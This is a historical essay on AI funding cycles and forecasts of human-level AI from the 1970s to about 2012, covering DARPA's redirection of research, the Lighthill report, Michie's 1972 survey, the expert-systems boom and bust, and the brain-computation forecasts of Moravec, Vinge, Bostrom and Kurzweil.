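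Licklider (1975), back for his second term as head of DARPA's computing office, warned his researchers in April of that year that this was ending. George Heilmeier, the agency's new director, wanted to know what the country's defences had gained from more than ten years and more than $50 million of basic AI research. Licklider wrote that most defence officials who heard this question answered "nothing" or that they did not know. Licklider and his staff replied that part of time-sharing had come out of AI, and that a few programs already matched human experts at narrow tasks. Heilmeier wanted computers that could read Morse code through noise and pick out key words in a stream of speech.

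Licklider reported that the budget for the part of his office that included AI would stay level for the time being, but the same money now had to pay for applications too. Some contracts would run for only about six months while the agency redirected the work. The change soon affected McCarthy at Stanford. In August, Russell (1975), a colleague of Licklider's, told McCarthy that his proposal asked for far more than was available, and that headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems".

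Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* reports that basic research shrank under Heilmeier and that the agency ended a speech-understanding project even though it had met its milestones. Telepolis adds that after Licklider left, Heilmeier chose David Russell to replace him, and universities received a smaller share of the budget. A project that met its targets could therefore still be ended if the director did not think it useful.

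Technology's Stories gives the more familiar explanation, that ARPA became disillusioned and began to cut funding when the pioneers failed to produce the machines they had promised, which would think, learn and create. Licklider's message is better evidence of what the agency's managers were thinking, because he was arguing with them at the time. In several pages, it mentions no missed date for human-level AI. The complaint was that AI had produced nothing the armed services wanted. Licklider had helped create that expectation in 1964, when he justified AI research as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, so the broken promise behind the redirection was his own assurance to the Pentagon that AI would be useful.

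### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the cut was limited to AI and followed a single report. The Science Research Council, which paid for much university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his report as a lay person's independent view of AI after two months with its literature. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40.

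Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them: advanced automation, such as work for factories, and the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. The third was a "bridge" of work on robots and general machine intelligence, which AI researchers said would connect the other two. He found little of value in it. His main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at each step has a thousand sequences to consider after three steps and ten billion after ten, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. Lighthill wrote that this had cancelled the gains from better computers in theorem proving and disappointed people's hopes. He praised one program from the bridge, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried out typed English instructions about toy blocks, but warned against generalizing from a single success.

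*What is science for?* also shows that the independence was partial. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached Lighthill in September 1971, and the council gave Lighthill initial guidance, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer". *Brain boxes* also mentions the council's worries about cost. Haigh says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

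Some of the reasons for wanting this were local. The Edinburgh group got a lot of publicity and did much research but little teaching, which annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Two of its leading figures had also left after disagreements. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote with satisfaction that the atmosphere after his report had let the university carry on with AI while "Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill also had a more general reason of his own, as he believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems, which the bridge did not.

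The council published the *Lighthill Report* together with comments by other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few AI experts, though Lighthill's list of about fifty contacts included Michie, McCarthy and Minsky. McCarthy (1990) remembered telling Lighthill in a public debate that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who worked on fluid dynamics, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was sorry that the BBC left this exchange out of its broadcast, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

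Some histories blame the Lighthill report for ending government support for AI at all but two British universities. Haigh considers it unclear whether the report had much effect outside Britain. Lighthill based his argument on disappointed hopes. AI researchers had presented narrow results as steps towards general intelligence, so he could fairly ask where those steps had led. But the council had doubts about Edinburgh before he began reading. If the laboratory had been cheaper and its staff on better terms with their neighbours, the same scientific record might not have led to a review.

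### The dispute over a winter in the 1970s

Histories that include a first AI winter usually date it from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes that winter on the basis of the AI community's size. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, which roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973 and almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh adds that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977 and that AI entered the ordinary computer science curriculum.

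Haigh's other evidence is weaker. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of books from 1970 to 1980, during the supposed winter. But its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was at its most generous, so the phrase's frequency is a poor guide to funding, though it may be a good guide to what authors were writing about.

Membership figures have a similar limit as evidence. Joining a special interest group costs little, and many of the new members worked at places that had never received a large military contract, so they had none to lose when DARPA changed its terms. Haigh accepts that any slowdown hit the famous laboratories hardest, and suggests that the field remembers it so strongly because the people there gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs.

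Nils Nilsson, a member of one of those laboratories and later a historian of the field, nevertheless dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975 to 1985. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he accepted that the Mansfield amendment and the Lighthill report had caused difficulties for basic research, but wrote that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up. This fits both Licklider's level budget and the memory of Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When Hillis returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult".

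Still, researchers in machine translation lost their funding, as did most of those in British AI. Research on neural networks suffered too, after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple networks could not do certain things. Researchers at MIT and Stanford lost freedom more than money, which was serious for someone like McCarthy, whose work on formal reasoning had no obvious military use.

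There is not enough evidence for a winter in the 1970s, if a winter requires a sharp fall in funding across the field. Neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser compiled yearly totals, so a moderate fall remains possible. The word "winter" suits Britain better than the United States, and open-ended research better than AI as a whole. Belief that human-level AI would arrive soon did fall sharply while the field was growing.

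### Michie's survey of 1972

Until 1972, the only recorded predictions were those a few prominent people chose to make. In a survey that year, 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field" were asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie reported the survey in 1973, and Muehlhauser gives the results.

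| Answer | Share | Dates implied |
|---|---:|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Only about a quarter of the respondents chose a date like the one Simon had given in 1960, and more than two in five expected it to take more than 50 years. The 59% who chose one of the first two answers were wrong, since no such machine existed by 2022.

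It is harder to say when the typical respondent expected human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which counts 63 respondents, the survey seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level AI in 30 years had to choose one of those two numbers. The middle respondent falls in the second row of the table, and AI Impacts records the median as 50 years. If the views in that row were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42. The last row is even less informative, because it groups someone who expected to wait 60 years with someone who expected to wait 600. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so guesses count as much as firm beliefs.

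Even with these limits, the survey makes it hard to describe the whole field as expecting human-level AI within a generation. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares it with the six public statements from before 1980 in AI Impacts' edited collection. All six predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, and the median for the whole collection is 30 years. If early statements were no more optimistic than later ones, each would have an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be one in 64. The survey respondents seem to have been less optimistic, since only two of the ten surveys since 2005 that AI Impacts compared with Michie's had a median further ahead.

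Timing may explain part of the gap between the famous predictions and those of the field as a whole. Most of the famous predictions were made between 1957 and 1970, and the survey came after machine translation had failed and the 1967 deadline for a computer chess champion had passed. Some who answered "more than 50 years" in 1972 might have given an earlier date in 1960. Part of the gap also comes from the usual difference between dates people volunteer and dates they give when asked. A third possibility is that most researchers had never shared the founders' optimism, and the survey results are not enough to distinguish among these explanations.

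The result is more believable because it went against Michie's interests. His laboratory was under review when the survey took place, and he published his colleagues' pessimistic date even though an early one would have helped him defend the laboratory.

### Fewer dates and wider ranges

By the mid-1970s AI researchers were openly uneasy about their reputation. In 1976 Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Daniel Crevier writes that older researchers realised during the decade that they had expected progress much too soon, and learned not to exaggerate. Muehlhauser found general agreement on this in the histories he read, although they differed on whether funding fell.

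The theory of computation gave them a further reason for caution. In the 1970s researchers found that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or worse. For NP-complete problems, the running time of every known method can grow explosively as the problem gets larger. This was a more exact form of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, and it suggested that faster computers and a few clever ideas would not be enough. It also shifted prestige from AI to theory. Four AI researchers had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, by 1975. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh counts nine theorists and no AI researchers among the winners over the next 19 years.

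McCarthy's 1977 guess of five to 500 years was so wide that it could hardly be wrong. In 1978 a reporter quoted him giving the same range for household robots, which suggests that it was a stock reply rather than a separate estimate for each machine. Converting the range into a single year makes little sense, because McCarthy did not commit himself to one and the result depends on how the middle is calculated. Armstrong's midpoint rule gives a date of about 2230, while the geometric mean of 50 years (ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper) gives 2027.

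Sponsors could not plan around McCarthy's answer, nor could critics later hold it against him. He had not given up on the goal, and in 2006 he explained his disappointment with the Dartmouth workshop by saying that "AI is harder than we thought". Others stopped naming dates and chose smaller goals. Nilsson recalled that sometime in the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solvers to programs with expert knowledge of one subject, partly because general intelligence had proved hard to build.

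## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s and its collapse

Expert systems were the first AI programs that companies bought in large numbers. Governments and investors then put far more money into AI, and much of the market collapsed before the 1980s ended. Hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI during this boom, which is hard to reconcile with the view that more funding leads people to predict it will arrive soon.

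### How XCON configured a computer

Customers of the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) chose from hundreds of parts. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others lacked necessary ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which slowed the factory, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program for it called R1, which DEC called XCON. It took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, usually about 90 components, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams showing the technician where everything went.

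*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program for configuring computers that had 772 rules, 480 of them specifically about configuration. Each rule had a set of conditions and a set of actions. For example, one rule applied when the program was assigning devices to controllers, a disk drive with two ports was still unassigned, and two controllers of the right type were free. The program then assigned the drive to both controllers and recorded the assignment. A database listed the properties of 420 components. The program repeatedly found rules whose conditions matched its description of the partly configured machine, applied one, and updated the description. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computing time.

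This procedure largely avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. On average, any of three rules could follow the one before, so a program that explored every sequence would never have finished. But DEC's engineers already knew what to do at nearly every step, and the rules' conditions were exact enough to pick out an acceptable action without trying the alternatives. The exception was placing modules along one of the machine's connecting channels, where the program sometimes had to try several arrangements. The drawback was that the knowledge applied only to DEC's products.

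McDermott began work on XCON in December 1978 by reading two manuals and taking five or six days of lessons. After about four months he had a version that could handle simple orders. He spent another four months showing its output to DEC's experts and, when they pointed out a mistake, correcting the rule responsible or splitting it in two. Late in 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, XCON configured all 50 properly. This was weak evidence, because the same orders had been used to find the errors, but by June 1980 XCON had configured more than 500 others.

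DEC then had to keep the rules up to date. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Stephen Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers DEC assigned to XCON were not AI specialists, and none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take it over. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to support such systems.

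*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that DEC's expert system XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so difficult to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone, and the second system may explain some of the difference. By 1989, according to Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column on the bust, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they would have cost about $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings.

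Few other expert systems were as valuable as XCON. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system. One full-time specialist could cost that much. XCON was therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary company would gain, but according to Time, it was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that companies could judge the technology by.

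### Where the money came from

Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled new ones appearing at the rate of "what seemed like one a week". Large corporations set up their own AI groups. In a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Their figures also cover robots, vision systems and specialised computers, so they overstate company spending on expert systems like XCON.

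Governments were responding to Japan, which in 1981 announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the development of expert systems at Stanford and co-founded three companies, campaigned to present it as a major economic threat. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium with government backing, and Europe set up a joint programme called ESPRIT. Britain's Alvey programme restored the money the government had cut after the Lighthill report. AI was only one part of the Fifth Generation project and of MCC, which also worked on chips and on how people use computers.

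The largest American programme was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. About 60% was for industry. Figures in the National Research Council's history show its effect on federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

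| Year | Without Strategic Computing | With Strategic Computing | Applied research as share of the larger total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1984 | 57 | 106 | 58% |
| 1985 | 94 | 157 | 60% |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 | 67% |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 | 69% |

The two totals differ by about $435 million over five years. Even without that money, federal spending nearly tripled. Most of the increase went to applied research, so agencies were paying mainly for usable systems.

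There were not enough people to do AI work. Roger Schank, a Yale AI researcher who had also started a company, said in 1984 that a DARPA representative had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to give it to. Anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job.

### What people promised

The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power, and none had much to do with expert systems. If booms lead people to make more predictions, the collection should contain a cluster made during the expert-systems boom, but it does not.

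The collection is too limited to prove that nobody made such predictions. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists and may have missed what the founders of expert-systems companies were telling investors. There is no known expert survey from the 1980s, so what people wrote and said at the time is better evidence.

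A 1982 Fortune article was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple, narrow programs work, but its opening could give readers the wrong impression. It compared genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asked whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". The article ended by saying that computer thought would need several breakthroughs and many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level". In 1984 the same writer called expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering" but expected them to outperform human experts in very few, highly specialised applications. Minsky and Schank told the magazine that the programs mostly used twenty-year-old methods that cheaper computers had made practical.

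Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, remembered drawing the same distinction when he read about expert systems in the early 1980s. He thought broad AI might be many years away, but programs that made an expert's decisions on a narrow task seemed to be "on the horizon or, at most, just over it". A hurried reader might have mistaken the 1982 article for a promise of human-level AI.

Some customers expected far more than the researchers did. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and thought an expert system already contained everything a person knew. John McDermott, however, found that people might say computers could do almost anything, but usually expected less than he did when he asked how a program could help with their own work. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, had noticed the same thing among the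 public.

Strategic Computing is harder to describe as a narrow programme. DARPA promoted it to Congress with three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle-management system for the Navy. But in Roland and Shiman's account, its planners envisaged machines that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", running ten billion instructions a second. If this was a target for the end of the ten-year plan, which began in 1983, it amounted to predicting something close to human-level AI by 1993.

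The phrase is the historians', though, and they found that even DARPA veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals. The plan itself listed speech recognition, language interfaces, vision and better expert systems. Each would be useful long before a machine could do everything a human mind can. Strategic Computing shows that some sponsors still had the larger ambition and were willing to fund it, but it is weak evidence that they expected to achieve it by a given year.

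The Fifth Generation project's promise of "intelligent computers" in ten years was not necessarily a prediction of human-level AI by that date. Part of the plan was to let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. A computer could have done that, and counted as intelligent by the standards of 1981, without being able to do most human work.

Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, started the Cyc project at MCC in the 1980s because he thought AI programs needed everyday knowledge as well as expertise. He planned to have people write an encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge in a form that a program could reason with. He estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work, the system would know enough to learn everything else from books and newspapers.

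Lenat estimated the amount of work rather than a date. He thought the job would take 50 people forty years, or 400 people five. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but those numbers may be for the whole consortium. The system now has about 30 million rules, but the move to learning from books did not happen as he had hoped. Lenat was clearly aiming at something near human-level AI, and he thought the date depended directly on funding.

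These cases make the evidence mixed, as Muehlhauser says, but they do not overturn his view that the boom was mainly about narrow products. The later collapse therefore showed that business plans and military schedules were wrong, but it provides very little evidence about how well people in the 1980s could predict human-level AI.

### The "Dark Ages of AI" panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting, which had begun to resemble a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale, who in 1976 had described the field as bordering on crackpottery, introduced the panel, which also included John McDermott, who wrote XCON. Drew McDermott said that researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years felt "deep unease", and asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen in five years. Strategic Computing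 would collapse because its vehicles did not work. The Fifth Generation would achieve nothing, and Japan's government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and money for anything connected with AI would disappear. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

According to the transcript in McDermott and colleagues, he thought neither this outcome nor a milder version was very likely, and he hoped that self-discipline and public education would prevent it.

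Schank was more worried that failure in business could spread to research. He said large companies were starting AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when these groups produced little, company presidents would complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within ten years and had not delivered them, and now thought he might not deliver them in fifty. He did not say that these results amounted to human-level AI, so he was not predicting when it would arrive. Still, he was a well-known researcher with his own company, and he was publicly moving his expectations later at the height of the boom.

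John McDermott doubted Schank's account of how customers would react. He argued that customers who got less than they had hoped for would still have something useful, and would become better informed rather than give up. When someone in the audience asked for expert systems other than XCON that had succeeded in the past five years, he could name several, but he could not say how widely people used them or how much money they saved, even though companies were spending heavily on the technology at the time.

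Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies selling AI machines and expert-system software, but thought government funding would continue and probably increase. Both forecasts were right for the next few years. He also said that the chance of DARPA abandoning an AI programme again, as it had abandoned speech research in the 1970s, was "nil". DARPA later gave up on its self-driving vehicle, though speech research went well under its Strategic Computing programme.

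Haigh's claim that the catastrophe was taking place "just as described" by the end of the decade is too strong. The vehicle project ended and most of the expert-systems industry did not last, but some start-ups prospered, including Gensym, founded in 1986. Japan's ten-year plan was still running in 1989, and federal funding for AI research was higher in 1988 than in any of the previous four years.

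The renaming had started before the bust. An audience member from one of the fifty largest American companies said his group of four was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". Researchers who worked on neural networks in the following years often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Anyone who searches only for "artificial intelligence" will therefore underestimate the size of the field.

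### How the boom ended

Companies found that expert systems, which were meant to replace scarce experts, required AI staff who were also scarce, and the shortage had driven up their wages. These staff had to interview specialists, write the rules and revise them whenever products or working practices changed. DEC could afford this because it used XCON for almost every computer it sold. Few other companies had a task that was repeated so often and in which human mistakes cost so much.

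The programs were also brittle, meaning they failed outside the narrow range of situations their rules covered. In March 1988 Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that the field had "recently entered the bust side" of its expectations for expert systems (Brooks 1988). He blamed rules that described the world too simply, and said that attempts to broaden them had been frustrating. He thought expert systems were mildly successful and would survive, and that neural networks were already the next fashion.

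Makers of specialised computers had a separate problem. AI programmers often worked in Lisp, a language McCarthy had developed, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it efficiently. These machines lost their market when Sun Microsystems and others rapidly improved their general-purpose workstations. Customers could stop buying Lisp machines and keep using expert systems, so the collapse of this visible part of the industry was due more to cheaper hardware than to disappointment with AI.

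DARPA had chosen its three applications partly to interest the armed services, which made failure harder to hide, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The programme had assumed that faster computers would be enough to make existing methods for vision, language and expert knowledge ready for large-scale use. They were not, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, although the work it had funded on a smaller vehicle at Carnegie Mellon was useful to later researchers.

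DARPA then changed the goals of its computer research, though it continued to fund it. In Roland and Shiman's account, the agency's managers kept the parts of Strategic Computing that had worked, dropped the weak ones and called the result high-performance computing. The new aim was to solve "grand challenges" that needed enormous amounts of numerical calculation, rather than to build machines that reasoned.

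*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises another explanation, offered later by the AI researcher James Hendler. He names three causes: American funding cuts in the 1970s whose effects were felt five to ten years later, researchers who disowned expert systems once they worked, and the fall in hardware prices. The third fits what happened to the Lisp machines. The second has some support, since Schank told the 1984 panel that he didn't much believe in expert systems and that companies should not confuse such products with AI.

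The first cause is less convincing as an explanation of funding, which was rising steeply when the delayed effects of the cuts Hendler cites should have been felt. But it may help explain the shortage of researchers. If the cuts meant that fewer students trained in AI during the 1970s, companies and DARPA would have had fewer people to hire when they began competing for researchers. That would have pushed up wages and left many corporate groups with inexperienced staff, as Schank had feared.

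Government funding did not collapse when the market did. Total federal spending on AI research rose from 1987 to 1988, although spending outside Strategic Computing fell from $165 million to $159 million. The worst of the winter came later for researchers than for companies, as grants became scarcer. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls continuing concern about a winter from 1993 to 1995. The winter was not worldwide, since South Korea steadily increased its funding for AI in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

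Expert systems survived the collapse on a smaller scale. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put the North American market at roughly $250 million a year, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. Some companies also built small expert systems into ordinary business software, whose users had no particular reason to know they were using AI.

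## Predictions made while AI was out of favour, 1988 to 2011

People began publishing dates for human-level AI again after the expert-systems boom, when grants for AI were hard to get. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls this period "the real AI winter" and describes a two-decade slump. Two of the period's best-known forecasters, Hans Moravec and David Waltz, worked in AI. The others were Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s supplied many of the predictions in the best-known collection.

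Most of these forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does and then worked out when computers would match it. Their dates depended on the price of computers, which kept falling because the computer industry had its own reasons to pay for better chips. Forecasters could therefore stay optimistic even when AI funding was scarce.

### From the retina to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its function fairly well, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

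1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.
4. In 1990, $1,000 bought a computer of 1 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS at the same price, computing power has to double between 26 and 27 times.

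Moravec thought that computers had doubled in power every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The slower rate gives a date of 2030 and the faster one about 2017. He concluded that home computers would have the necessary power "before 2030". He expected supercomputers to have it about twenty years sooner, but thought their owners would reserve such expensive machines for problems that people could not solve.

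The predicted date is not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is ten times too low, the date is five years later with a doubling time of 18 months. Changing the doubling time from 12 months to 18 makes the date 13 years later.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the match only weakly supports the estimate.

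In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecasts changed. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. As late as 1978, his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that human equivalence could come "perhaps by the next decade". When no such project appeared, he began to rely on the ordinary fall in computer prices, and by the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine with the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030. Over the same years his estimate of that power rose tenfold, and by 1998 it had risen tenfold again. His date moved later partly because he stopped expecting a government to fund a project on Apollo's scale.

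### The other forecasters' dates

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) thought that people could achieve AI "perhaps within our lifetimes". He estimated that the most powerful computers had at most one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. Closing that gap would take 22 doublings, or 33 years at one doubling every 18 months. Waltz nevertheless expected hardware to be the easiest part. He was a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, which built computers with many processors working at once, so he had a commercial interest in the kind of hardware he recommended.

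At a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that intelligence greater than any human's would exist within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Aware of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction covered more than AI, as he would also have counted a computer network that "woke up", or people working very closely with computers.

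Vinge also reported on a workshop that Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another thought single neurons might do far more than most people assumed, so computers could be ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take fifty years if computing power doubled every 18 months.

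Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second as a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For an upper estimate of roughly 10^17, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and that AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access. He also made "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns.

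From this he outlined a case for expecting superintelligence, meaning an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had meant only to outline a case. He gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, so that year was not his median forecast.

Kurzweil predicted when a machine would be able to pass the Turing test, and chose 2029 in his bet with Mitchell Kapor. In 2006 he told AI@50, a Dartmouth conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, that such a machine would exist within 25 years, and many attendees disagreed. He too extrapolated the growth of computing. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) had described two ways of imitating intelligence: using massive computing power to examine every possible action and reply, and connecting many simulated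 neurons in a network.

| Forecaster | Year made | What the date is for | Date named | Years ahead |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Moravec | 1998 | A home computer with the brain's power | before 2030 | up to 32 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | A supercomputer with the brain's power | 2004 to 2024 | 6 to 26 |
| Kurzweil | 2006 | A machine that passes the Turing test | by 2031 | up to 25 |

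Three of the four latest dates are 2030 or 2031, but their closeness is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the forecasters were extending the same trend. Bostrom and most of the 1992 workshop's participants also used Moravec's work.

Amateurs made similar calculations. In *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Witham (1997) estimated that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a million times as many as a workstation of the day. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, or thirty years at 18 months each. Witham recalled having predicted, in the late 1970s, a date of about 2025. Another member of the list had done the same calculation and got the same result, and wondered how many others had too.

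### Enough hardware without the right program

A computer as powerful as the brain still needs intelligent software, and computer prices cannot be used to predict when someone will write it. Moravec argued that the software was less of a problem than AI's record suggested. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper ones. After 1990 the power of those machines doubled every year, and by 1998 AI programs could recognise speech and robots could drive across country. If weak hardware had caused AI's earlier failures, those failures were poor evidence of how hard the software was to write.

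In an exchange published with the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, someone could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. It is a good question, because AI's pioneers had some of the largest computers of their day and still expected far too much of them. Moravec thought that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had gone wrong by copying only conscious thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs far more computing and knowledge. He proposed developing robots in stages, roughly as animal brains had evolved.

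The other forecasters also considered software. Vinge expected many false starts and thought machines would probably become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Waltz saw no way to extend traditional AI methods to humanlike intelligence. He argued that writing the whole program by hand would be too slow and unreliable, so the system would have to learn much of its structure from experience.

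The hardware forecasts did well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain and within the years Bostrom had given. But in a postscript that year Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and twenty years later there was still no human-level AI. A defender of the method can reply that Moravec's estimate was too low. Bostrom also calculated in the postscript that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The range from 10^14 to 2 × 10^19 covers about 26 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months, which makes the method hard to refute and not much use for predicting a date.

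The forecasters were better at guessing the type of software solution than its timing. In 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed, a neural network called AlexNet easily won a major image-recognition contest. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, its designers ran it on graphics processors, a cheap source of computing power. They trained it using backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors. Bostrom had written that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well.

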